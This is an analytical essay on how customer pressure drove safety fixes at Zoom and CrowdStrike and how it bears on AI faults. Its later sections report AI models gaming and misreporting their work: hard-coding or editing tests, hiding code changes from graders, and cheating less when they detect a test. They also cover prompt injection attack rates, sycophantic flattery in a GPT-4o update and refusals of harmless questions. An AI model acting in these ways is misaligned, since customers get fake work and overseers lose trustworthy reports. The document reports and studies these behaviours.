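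In May Zoom bought Keybase, a small encryption company, to help it build the end-to-end encryption it had already advertised. Yuan said in early June that free users would not get it, partly because Zoom wanted to help the FBI when people used the service for bad purposes. His concern was serious, because someone who abuses children on camera can open a free account under a false name, and if Zoom can't see the call, investigators lose a source of evidence.

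Privacy groups objected that activists and other people who couldn't pay also needed protection. On 17 June Zoom reversed its decision and promised end-to-end encryption to free users who verified a phone number. Zoom released the feature in October.

Free users had no subscriptions to cancel, but Zoom depended on them to bring in paying customers. Customers wanted privacy, while any harm from hindering criminal investigations would fall mostly on other people. Customer demand can therefore favour one kind of safety at the expense of another. The phone check was a compromise that made anonymous abuse a little harder.

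Tomei and colleagues describe the result as "universal end-to-end encryption", which is true only in that everyone could use it. The host had to turn it on, and doing so disabled features such as recording to Zoom's cloud and joining by telephone. Most meetings presumably continued without it.

### What the settlement added

In November 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, announced a settlement with Zoom. The FTC alleged that Zoom had misled people about end-to-end encryption since at least 2016. It also alleged that Zoom left some recorded meetings unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days and installed software on Apple computers that bypassed a safeguard in the Safari browser.

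Zoom's 2020 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to run a security programme, check updates for flaws before releasing them, stop making misleading claims, and have an independent assessor examine its security every two years. The order lasts 20 years and included no fine. Two of the five commissioners voted against it, partly because it gave nothing to the customers Zoom had misled. Zoom later settled a separate class action for $85 million, from which a subscriber could claim $25 or 15% of what they had paid, whichever was more.

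By November customers had already obtained safer defaults, stronger encryption and the first version of real end-to-end encryption, so the FTC settlement made few noticeable repairs. It mainly made the changes last. A school district can refuse to use Zoom this month, but it can't easily check whether Zoom's statements about its encryption will be true in 2035. The order requires someone to check, and the FTC can seek penalties for violations.

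Officials may also have influenced Zoom's work. New York's attorney general had written to the company about its security two days before Yuan announced the halt, and users had begun to sue. Still, customers were leaving the week of the halt, seven months before the FTC's settlement.

### How one file crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon product puts a program called a sensor on each computer. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so that it can start early and resist attackers who try to switch it off. An error in that part can therefore crash the whole computer.

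CrowdStrike sent out two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor changed its code, and cautious customers could stay a version or two behind while others discovered the bugs. Content files specified new kinds of behaviour for the existing sensor to look for, and CrowdStrike sent these to every customer at once, including those who had chosen to delay new versions. Those customers had shown that they wanted protection from bad updates, but the harmful update in 2024 was a content file, so staying on an older version didn't protect them.

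Early on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a content file with rules that used 21 pieces of information, but its sensor supplied only 20. Earlier files had let the missing item take any value, so the sensor never tried to read it. The new file required the sensor to compare the 21st item with a particular value. The sensor read past the end of its list into memory it wasn't supposed to use, and Windows crashed.

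CrowdStrike's checking program had approved the file because it was also written for a sensor that supplied 21 items. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed every time they started, before they could download the correction. Someone usually had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included many at airlines, banks and hospitals, the sort of organisations that buy Falcon.

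A staged release would have limited the damage. The vendor sends an update to a small group of computers, watches for trouble, and then sends it to larger groups. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed and the other 8.4 million could have kept running. Delta Air Lines claimed in a lawsuit that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the July update on one computer, according to the judge's summary quoted by Stempel.

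Speed matters in security because making 99% of customers wait an hour for protection could expose some of them to a new attack that is already spreading. But the CrowdStrike crash happened immediately, so even a ten-minute first stage would probably have caught it. A vendor can save its fastest releases for real emergencies.

### Losses and who paid them

Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the CrowdStrike failure cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that. CyberCube put insured losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion. These estimates are rough, since both firms made them within days of the failure and sell services to people worried about such losses.

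The outage cost CrowdStrike far less. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to CrowdStrike's accounts, lists $60.1 million in expenses after insurance for the year to January 2025 and $117.7 million for the following year. CrowdStrike added $18.1 million for the three months to April 2026. The total of about $196 million is 3.6% of the Parametrix estimate, but excludes the value of discounts and extra products CrowdStrike gave customers.

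Even so, CrowdStrike would have saved money by preventing the failure. It already knew how to release sensor updates in stages, and doing the same for content files would almost certainly have cost much less than $196 million. Weak incentives are therefore only part of the explanation. A firm's incentive to prevent a disaster also depends on how likely it thinks the disaster is, and managers seem to have thought that content files were too simple to crash a computer. If they had put the chance of such an outage at 1% a year, preventing it would have seemed worth only about $2 million a year.

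CrowdStrike's standard contract limits what it owes a customer to roughly the fees that customer paid. Delta, the worst-affected US airline, cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, though it saved $50 million on fuel. CrowdStrike's lawyer expected any damages to be capped at a few million dollars, according to 2LT International News. A $5 million payment would cover 1% of Delta's $500 million net loss, a smaller share than the service credit covered in the earlier online shop example.

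### Delta's lawsuit

Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024, and in May 2025 a judge let Delta try to prove gross negligence, or extreme carelessness. This claim matters most because a contract in Georgia generally can't excuse gross negligence. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could pursue much of its case. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasised that the judge had rejected claims of fraud, product liability and deceptive practices, and said her ruling suggested that the contract's liability cap would still apply. It also noted that Georgia courts dismiss a claim at this stage only if they are certain it can't succeed. Delta can now present its evidence, but it has not yet proved that CrowdStrike owes it damages.

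In March 2026 Delta and CrowdStrike were still gathering evidence for the case. CrowdStrike's next quarterly report, in June, again gave no estimate of what this case and the other claims might cost. More than two years after the outage, Delta's suit had mostly added to CrowdStrike's legal bills rather than compensating anyone.

Delta will also have to explain why it took so long to recover. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed the airline's outdated systems and its refusal of their help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Both companies have an interest in that explanation, but other airlines did recover faster. Delta might fairly bear some of the loss even if CrowdStrike was grossly negligent.

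Some large customers may have recovered money more quietly. In July 2026 United Airlines' insurer told a court that third parties had already fully compensated the airline for its outage losses (Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*). The insurer was trying to avoid paying, so its claim should be treated with some caution. CrowdStrike acknowledges that it offered settlements to certain customers, but describes the amount as immaterial and expects its insurance to cover all of it.

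Stranded passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike. A group sued the company for negligence, but a federal court dismissed the case in June 2025, and their appeal was still pending in March 2026. Outsiders were fortunate that the failure also cost CrowdStrike's customers a great deal of money, because the same repair protected them both.

### Why so few customers left

CrowdStrike reported that it kept 97% of its recurring subscription revenue after the outage, not counting extra purchases. The rate had fallen by less than half a percentage point. This is limited evidence of loyalty, because subscriptions generally last one to three years and many customers had no chance to cancel at first. A company that signed a three-year contract just before the outage will not have to decide whether to renew until July 2027.

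CrowdStrike also worked to keep customers from leaving. Its compensation packages included discounts, free products, flexible payments and longer subscriptions. These made up for some of the harm, but longer subscriptions also delay when customers compare rivals, and customers who accept several free products have more to replace if they leave. Morningstar's *CrowdStrike earnings* judged that discounts for buying more products together were meeting real demand.

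The outage hurt sales. CrowdStrike told investors that customers were delaying purchases and that deals were taking longer to close. Its shares fell about 11% on the day of the outage and roughly a third within a few weeks. The company had been worth more than $80 billion, so this loss was much larger than any bill it had received from customers.

The damage to CrowdStrike didn't last. In November 2026 it reported that it had added $419.2 million of annual recurring revenue in a quarter, 58% more than a year earlier, and agreed to buy the security company Zscaler for about $43.9 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026). By then most customers on one- or two-year contracts had been able to leave, so contracts alone can't explain why they stayed. Replacing Falcon means installing a new program on every computer and retraining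 the staff who respond to attacks, and many customers probably still thought Falcon was good at stopping intruders.

### Changes to Falcon and Windows

Within a week of the crash, CrowdStrike promised to release content files in stages and let customers decide when to receive them. It also made the sensor check the length of its list before reading from it, corrected the program that checks content files, expanded its tests, and hired two outside firms to review its code and release process. Any one of the first few measures might have prevented the outage, but having several is sensible because the next mistake will probably be different.

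Microsoft hadn't written the faulty file, but the public had seen Windows crash. In November 2024 the company announced the Windows Resiliency Initiative, which it presented as building on its wider security overhaul. From April 2025 it required security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and watch for problems. The requirement applied to CrowdStrike's competitors even if they hadn't caused an outage themselves.

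In July 2025 Microsoft began giving some security companies a preview of tools that would let their products run outside the kernel. If a program crashes there, Windows can usually keep running and restart it. But a security product outside the kernel may see less and be easier for an attacker to disable, so Microsoft has to provide safe ways to do what these products used to do for themselves. The move was gradual, and vendors could keep using the kernel in the meantime. Microsoft also introduced a feature that downloads repairs to computers that can't start, which would have spared IT staff from fixing many machines in person in 2024.

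Apple had started moving security products out of its kernel about five years before the CrowdStrike crash. After the crash, a Microsoft spokesman blamed a 2009 agreement with the European Commission that requires Microsoft to give outside security companies the same access to Windows as its own security products have. The rule protected competition, and rivals had reason to fear that Microsoft would otherwise favour itself. But Microsoft could have complied by moving all security products, including its own, out of the kernel, and before the crash it had not been embarrassed enough to take on that work.

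### What made the firms act

Both firms paid for safety work after their failures, although Zoom had received earlier warnings. Dropbox, a Zoom customer, had been paying hackers since 2018 to find flaws in Zoom and had passed on the results. Zoom took more than three months to fix one serious flaw. It treated the repairs as urgent only after the publicity of 2020, not when a single well-informed customer reported the problems.

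The threat of customers leaving is the most convincing explanation for Zoom's safety work. Customers could leave immediately, some did, and the company concentrated on the problems they complained about. Damage to Zoom's reputation helped turn a few departures into a general threat, because every news report of a school's ban reached thousands of other schools that were still choosing a service.

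Few of CrowdStrike's customers could leave that quickly, yet after its failure it took even less time to promise staged releases than Zoom had taken to deliver most of its repairs. CrowdStrike's concern for its reputation among future buyers explains this speed better than the risk of customers leaving at once. It wanted existing customers to renew and buy more products, and it had to persuade new ones to let its software run in the core of their computers. Lawyers had surely warned it about lawsuits too, but Delta didn't sue until three months after CrowdStrike had announced its main repairs.

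Litigation could matter more for the next vendor. If the cap on damages in Delta's contract with CrowdStrike holds, other software firms will mainly have to consider their own losses before releasing an untested update to everyone. They will also have to consider their customers' losses if Delta proves gross negligence and recovers much more than the cap.

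## AI faults that customers notice

Companies now use AI models to write software, answer questions from the public and handle email. When a model does this work badly, the company that bought it is usually harmed first. For example, a program may fail after passing every test, a chatbot may describe a refund policy that doesn't exist, or an agent may follow instructions that an outsider planted in a document. The same faults worry researchers in alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A frontier lab could therefore make its models safer in these respects just by trying to keep its customers.

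Buyers seem to care about AI faults. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, 66% complained of AI answers that were "almost right, but not quite", more than chose any other frustration. AI competes with Stack Overflow's website, where people answer programming questions, but McKinsey's survey of companies that year had similar results. Nearly a third of respondents said inaccurate AI output had harmed their organisation. Gartner's advice to block AI browsers shows that corporate buyers also took prompt injection seriously.

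Little of the labs' published research addressed this concern. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined papers that five large AI companies released between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4% dealt with high-stakes problems of deployed products, a category that included hallucinations, coding errors, misinformation and medical uses. The count leaves out system cards (the long reports on testing that labs release with new models). It also leaves out unpublished work, and labs have a good reason to keep ways of making their products more accurate from their rivals.

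### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Suppose a shop asks an AI model to write a program that calculates delivery charges from the weight of a parcel. The shop supplies two tests. A 2 kg parcel should cost $6 and a 5 kg parcel $9. After failing to work out the formula, the model writes this:

```
if the parcel weighs 2 kg, charge $6
if the parcel weighs 5 kg, charge $9
otherwise, charge $0
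```

Both tests pass, but the shop then delivers every 3 kg parcel for free. This is reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on a task by taking a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose. Taucher (2025) quotes Anthropic's definitions of two common forms. Hard-coding, the form in this example, means writing a program that directly outputs the expected answers, and special-casing means writing one that is too narrow but still passes the tests.

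Labs teach models the habit by accident. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever scored well. If a program grades the delivery calculator by running the two tests, the fake version scores as high as a real one and may be easier for the model to find.

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, released with the model in February 2025, disclosed that the model occasionally wrote code that just returned the values needed to pass a test, or changed the test to match its faulty code. It usually did this after several attempts at a real solution had failed. Anthropic found the problem in its own evaluations before customers noticed it. Testing with users had missed it because it was rare in normal use, but programmers complained about it soon after the release.

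By May, Anthropic was advertising its Claude 4 models as 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to take shortcuts on tasks susceptible to them. Customers had to take the company's word for such figures, some of which were wrong. In September, Anthropic (2025) corrected the Claude 4 system card's results for a set of impossible coding tasks, a month after publishing the right numbers in another document.

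Impossible tasks are a good test for cheating because the model should report that the task can't be done, and any passing solution must be a hack. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0% of such tasks, or 37.5% when told not to. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, hacked 37.5%, or 20.0% when told not to. At that rate, a customer who forbade cheating would still have received a fake solution to one in five impossible tasks.

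Anthropic made faster progress on getting its models to disclose problems in their work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, in one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work in 65.2% of cases and Claude Fable 5 did so in 4.6%. In another test, Anthropic (2026) asked newer models to summarise records of training sessions in which Claude had hidden code changes from the program grading it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time.

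An honest summary helps the shop a lot because it can reject the delivery calculator before using it. But the summary doesn't fix the underlying problem. Claude was still hiding changes from graders during training, which is why Anthropic had plenty of records to use in its test.

### Why a commercial nuisance matters for safety

In November 2025 Anthropic published an experiment that linked these shortcuts to much worse behaviour. Its researchers took a model that had only learned to predict text, gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, and trained it by reinforcement learning on some of the coding tasks they used for real products. It learned to cheat, as they had expected. It also began to fake agreement with its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious people and reason about harmful goals, though nobody had trained it to do so. When the researchers used it as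 a coding agent, it tried to sabotage their work, including the code for the study.

The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a customer who tested it only by chatting would have found nothing wrong.

The researchers found three remedies that worked: preventing the model from cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats with permission isn't learning to break rules in general.

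Only the first of these remedies is sure to help the shop with its delivery charges. Inoculation could remove the danger that worries alignment researchers but still leave the customer with fake programs. A lab could also satisfy its customers but leave the danger in place, by training away the clumsy hacks they notice and not the subtle ones. Customer demand pays for the safety benefit only if the lab chooses to fix the tasks that reward cheating.

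The experiment gives labs a reason to take the problem more seriously than lost sales alone would justify. It doesn't prove that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was dangerous, because the researchers told their model how to cheat.

### Less cheating, or better recognition of tests

The easiest fix is to ask a model not to cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested how well this works by giving 22 models 23 cybersecurity puzzles under three sets of instructions and checking all 1,518 attempts. With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of attempts but solved only 26.1% honestly. They cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading answer files left on the testing system.

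The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the testing system, which is harder to spot. A company that adds "don't cheat" to its instructions will therefore reduce cheating but may miss the cheating that remains.

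Better training should help more than a warning, and the newest models look better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran tests designed to tempt coding agents to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, about 30%.

In one test where Fable 5.2 did cheat, peralice added a sentence to the start of the instructions to tell the model that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. With the same sentence, the previous version's rate (Fable 5.1) fell only from 57% to 53%. Some of Fable 5.2's reports also gave slightly different numbers from the ones in its programs' code, which at first misled peralice into thinking that the graders had made a mistake.

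This work took a couple of days, and peralice called it very tentative. The 34% and 7% come from a single artificial task. Even so, the results suggest a troubling explanation for part of the improvement. A model that behaves well when it recognises a test will get better scores without becoming equally reliable for customers, because their projects don't include a notice that behaviour is being measured.

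In 43% of Anthropic's audit sessions with Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those with Opus 5.5, awareness of being tested appeared to shape something the model did, according to company figures cited in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). A buyer would need to know whether this made the models behave better or worse, but Anthropic published little about that.

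Anthropic has acknowledged that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. It said in 2026 that it had renewed its efforts to repair or remove training tasks that reward misbehaviour. This addresses the cause, but customers can't see the training tasks. They can only check whether they find fewer fake solutions, and they would also find fewer if models got better at hiding them.

Customers also reward some improvements much more readily than others. *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, by the security company Endor Labs, reports a test in which Fable 5.2 wrote working code for 64.8% of tasks and secure code for 36.9%, so at least 27.9% of the tasks ended with a program that worked but wasn't secure. Compared with Fable 5.1, the new model cost 72% less and took a median of 1.9 minutes per task instead of 7.2, but its code was no more secure.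 Customers would notice the lower price and faster speed on the first day, but might not discover an insecure program for years. Endor Labs sells tools for finding insecure code, so it benefits from such results.

Customers sometimes like it when a model exploits a loophole. In a simulated airline test, Claude Opus 4.5 was supposed to refuse to change a passenger's cheap ticket. Instead, it upgraded the ticket and then changed it, because the rules let passengers change more expensive ones. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the benchmark scored this as a failure, although testers and customers had praised this kind of creative problem solving. The passenger would be delighted, but the airline, which pays for the model, might not be. Clearer rules stopped the behaviour, but a company can write them only for loopholes it has thought of.

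### Why guessing pays

Language models also state falsehoods confidently, which people call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI or had done the research there, so the paper's criticism of how labs measure their models came partly from within a lab.

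Kalai and colleagues trace language models' factual errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as how to spell a plural, follow a pattern it can learn, but birthdays don't. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

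According to Kalai and colleagues, the second stage of training often teaches the model to guess when it should say that it doesn't know, because labs want high scores on tests that reward guessing. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know."

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and both can answer 60 without guessing. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 40. The second guesses and gets a quarter of them right, which adds 10 correct answers and 30 false ones.

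| Penalty for a wrong answer | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 70 |
| One-third of a point | 60 | 60 |
| One point | 60 | 40 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the bold model wins by ten points even though it gave 30 wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. A hospital could reasonably want a larger penalty than someone looking for the name of a film.

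Kalai and colleagues think a separate test for hallucinations wouldn't be enough while the best-known tests still reward bluffing, so they want to change how those tests are scored. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA (hard science questions) and SWE-bench (programming).

Buyers share some of the blame, since they use these scores to compare models. The scores partly make up for buyers knowing less about the models than the labs do, but they also lead the labs to focus on whatever the tests measure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones. That preference also contributes to sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users. Customers are more likely to be annoyed by "I don't know" than by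 a false answer, because they may never find out that the answer is false.

Customers often get no warning that an AI model's answer is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers expressed no doubt. Doubt was also a poor guide to which answers were wrong. On a test that included questions with essential information missing, 64.0% of the answers that expressed doubt were wrong, compared with 40.2% of the rest.

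When the questions left out something essential, the models usually either requested it or answered as if nothing were missing. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers included an explicit assumption or a note about the gap. A good human assistant constantly flags such gaps ("I've assumed you mean the Paris office"), and doing the same would be an easy improvement for the models.

Anthropic now weighs right answers against wrong ones in one of its own tests, which covers 41 subjects and is taken without looking anything up. By that measure Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat Sonnet 5, though it gave slightly more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reported that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. Its net score was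 slightly lower than Mythos 5's, with the difference within the margin of error.

Newer models can recall more facts, but the incentive to guess remains. Web search reduces the number of facts a model has to store, which may satisfy most customers, but it doesn't teach the model when to decline to answer.

### Nearly always right

A model can also fail at tasks it is clearly able to do. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, 544 in all, and asked each question six times.

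The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 right answers. The average for the same five models fell to 85.8%.

Some fall is inevitable. A model that was right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because errors cluster on particular pictures, so a model may always fail on one and never on another. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on every try and half from questions it sometimes got right.

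Consistent and intermittent errors are different problems for a buyer. If a model always miscounts overlapping keys, a company can discover this in a trial and give the job to a person. An error that appears on one try in six may go unnoticed in the trial and turn up months later in a customer's order.

Small differences on a single try also conceal large ones in consistency:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right 16 times in a row |
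|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are further apart in the second column than in the first, so a buyer who saw only the first might think them nearly interchangeable. Part of the gap comes from Opus 5.5's caution. It refused to answer 1.6% of the time, even though the questions were harmless, and these refusals lowered its score in the second column by 4.4 points.

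These figures exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model got wrong while they were preparing the test. People also did less well than the title implies. They answered 90.8% of the tested questions correctly, below the best models, even though the researchers had dropped any question that fewer than three of four people could solve. Nobody measured whether the same person would be right 16 times in a row. But employers know roughly what mistakes a tired clerk makes, and they have less experience with software that can prove theorems but also miscounts mugs.

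Customers can buy some consistency by paying for a model to reason longer. This raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score for 16 right answers from 63.1% to 80.5%. Nearly all of the gain was in non-visual tasks. The model's score on mathematics and step-by-step procedures rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, while its score on pictures rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers, so extra reasoning hides the easier part of the problem without addressing the main cause.

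### Instructions from strangers

Prompt injection, which made the Comet browser post a user's login code on Reddit, also threatens any company that lets an agent read its email, since anyone can send the company an email. The company itself would be harmed if, for example, the agent forwarded a confidential contract to a competitor. Giving the agent access to more files and accounts makes it more useful, but also increases what an attacker could do with it.

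Labs have made quick progress here. The security company Gray Swan and British and American government institutes developed a test that gives an attacker 15 attempts to mislead a model. Anthropic reports that the attacker's chance of success was 83.2% against Claude Haiku 4.5, its small, cheap model of 2025, 7.1% against Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, and 1.0% against the more capable Opus 5.5. The test also covers other developers' models, so buyers can compare how well rival products resist attack, which customers of Microsoft's cloud could never do.

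When Haiku 5.5 operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded 24.4% of the time, compared with 0.2% for coding. A company could sensibly let it write programs but not browse the web freely.

Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained against earlier Claude models. It tried 54 situations 200 times each, or 10,800 attempts. The same company page gives results for requests that come from the model's own user and would harm other people, such as writing malicious software:

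| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider succeeds within 15 attempts | 83.2% | 7.1% |
| Trained attacker succeeds on a coding task | 58% | Under 0.1% |
| Trained attacker succeeds on a computer task | 19% | Under 0.1% |
| Model doesn't refuse its user's harmful coding request | 33.4% | 15.7% |
| Model doesn't refuse its user's harmful computer task | 41.1% | 17.4% |

Every measure improved, but successful attacks on the customer fell by more than 90%, while failures to refuse a harmful customer fell by a little over half. The tests differ in difficulty, and no one should expect the last two rows to reach zero, because a request to break into a website can be legitimate if the user owns it. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if customers were paying for the work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 shows a sharper contrast. That model matched or beat Opus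 5 on every reported test of prompt injection, but refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

Even a 1% success rate can be too high, because sending 1,000 emails costs an attacker almost nothing. If attackers' 1.0% success rate against Opus 5.5 were spread evenly over the 15 attempts, and each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and most attackers are less skilled than Gray Swan's.

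The underlying weakness is that a language model receives its user's instructions and a stranger's email both as text. Training makes the model much better at telling them apart but doesn't guarantee that it will. Anthropic measured its models without the extra protections it adds to its products, and those should help further. A company can also limit the damage by restricting what an agent can access, for example by not letting an agent that summarises email send any. This resembles a browser's sandbox and likewise makes the product less convenient.

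### What the contracts promise

In 2025 OpenAI guaranteed 99.9% uptime to business customers who reserved capacity in advance, and Anthropic set a target of 99.5% for its priority service, which would allow 3.6 hours of downtime a month. But neither company promised in its standard business terms that its models' answers would be true, and Anthropic told customers not to rely on factual claims without checking them.

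A lab can measure its own uptime, but it would find it hard to price a promise about its error rate, which depends on what customers ask. A model that adds up invoices almost perfectly may be very bad at reading a blurred photograph of one. A large customer could negotiate a standard for a particular job, such as 99% accuracy on 1,000 sample invoices, and a lab eager for the contract might agree.

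Labs have been much more generous about copyright. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers of its AI assistants if someone sued them over the output, and to pay any damages. OpenAI and Anthropic made similar promises to business customers by the end of that year. Customers generally lose this protection if they switch off the safety filters or set out to copy someone's work.

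Strauss and colleagues counted nearly 30 copyright lawsuits against AI developers by early 2025. These lawsuits gave customers a specific reason to worry, and customers could not check what a model had been trained on. The labs knew what was in the training data and would have to fight these cases anyway, so it cost them relatively little to take on the customers' share of the risk, and doing so removed an obstacle to sales.

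A copyright indemnity doesn't cover false answers, so the company that uses the AI bears their cost. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$650 in damages after the chatbot on its website wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline had argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said.

Insurers have begun to sell cover for AI faults. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by an AI system performing worse than expected. The insurer tests the system first. If a chatbot's accuracy then drops from 95% to 85%, the policy may pay for the resulting claims. It would not cover losses from a steady 5% error rate that was known from the start.

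Insurance against AI faults gives the insurer a financial reason to measure how well a model works, and buyers could learn something from the premium that a lab's own tests don't show. But the market is young, and late in 2025 several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. They feared that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. Cloud customers create the same kind of risk when they all depend on Amazon.

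## When AI customers ask for less caution

Customers usually want an AI model that solves problems honestly and ignores instructions from strangers, and labs have made progress on both. But customers can reward a lab for being less careful. In 2025 and 2026, many ChatGPT users responded well to flattery, large companies objected to a system for catching hackers, and the US military demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on military use of Claude.

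Customer demand for caution depends largely on whom the model would harm. Suppose a school buys an AI tutor for its pupils. If the tutor makes arithmetic mistakes, parents complain to the school, which complains to the seller. If the tutor praises every weak essay, the pupils learn less but may like it better. And if a pupil uses it to write cruel messages to a child at another school, the victim has no dealings with the seller.

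### Training on approval

Labs train chatbots partly on people's opinions of their answers, so the models learn to be clear, polite and correct, which people like. They can also learn to agree with people. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how a sycophantic model's replies "exploit quirks in the human evaluators" instead of getting better.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he plans to spend his savings on opening a café in a street that already has four. An honest reply, which points out the competition, scores 8 out of 10 for accuracy and helpfulness but 4 for approval. A flattering reply, which calls the plan inspired, scores 6 for accuracy and helpfulness and 9 for approval. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.6. At 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, 6.9 to 6.8. Training would then push the model towards flattery, even though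 accuracy and helpfulness still counted for more than twice as much as approval.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a mistake of this kind with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update in April 2025 added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model handled memory and recent information. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI came to believe that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

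Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI's researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because it gave more weight to the good results than to a few testers' unease.

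The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT was praising virtually any idea and even supporting delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

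CrowdStrike could have caught its faulty file by sending it to a few computers first, because those computers would have crashed. OpenAI did test its update on a few users first, but they liked the fault, which made the company more confident in the update. Average results can also hide harm to the people most at risk. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A trial with 10,000 randomly chosen weekly users would include about 15 such people. If a new version harmed all 15 and slightly pleased everyone else, the trial would look like a success.

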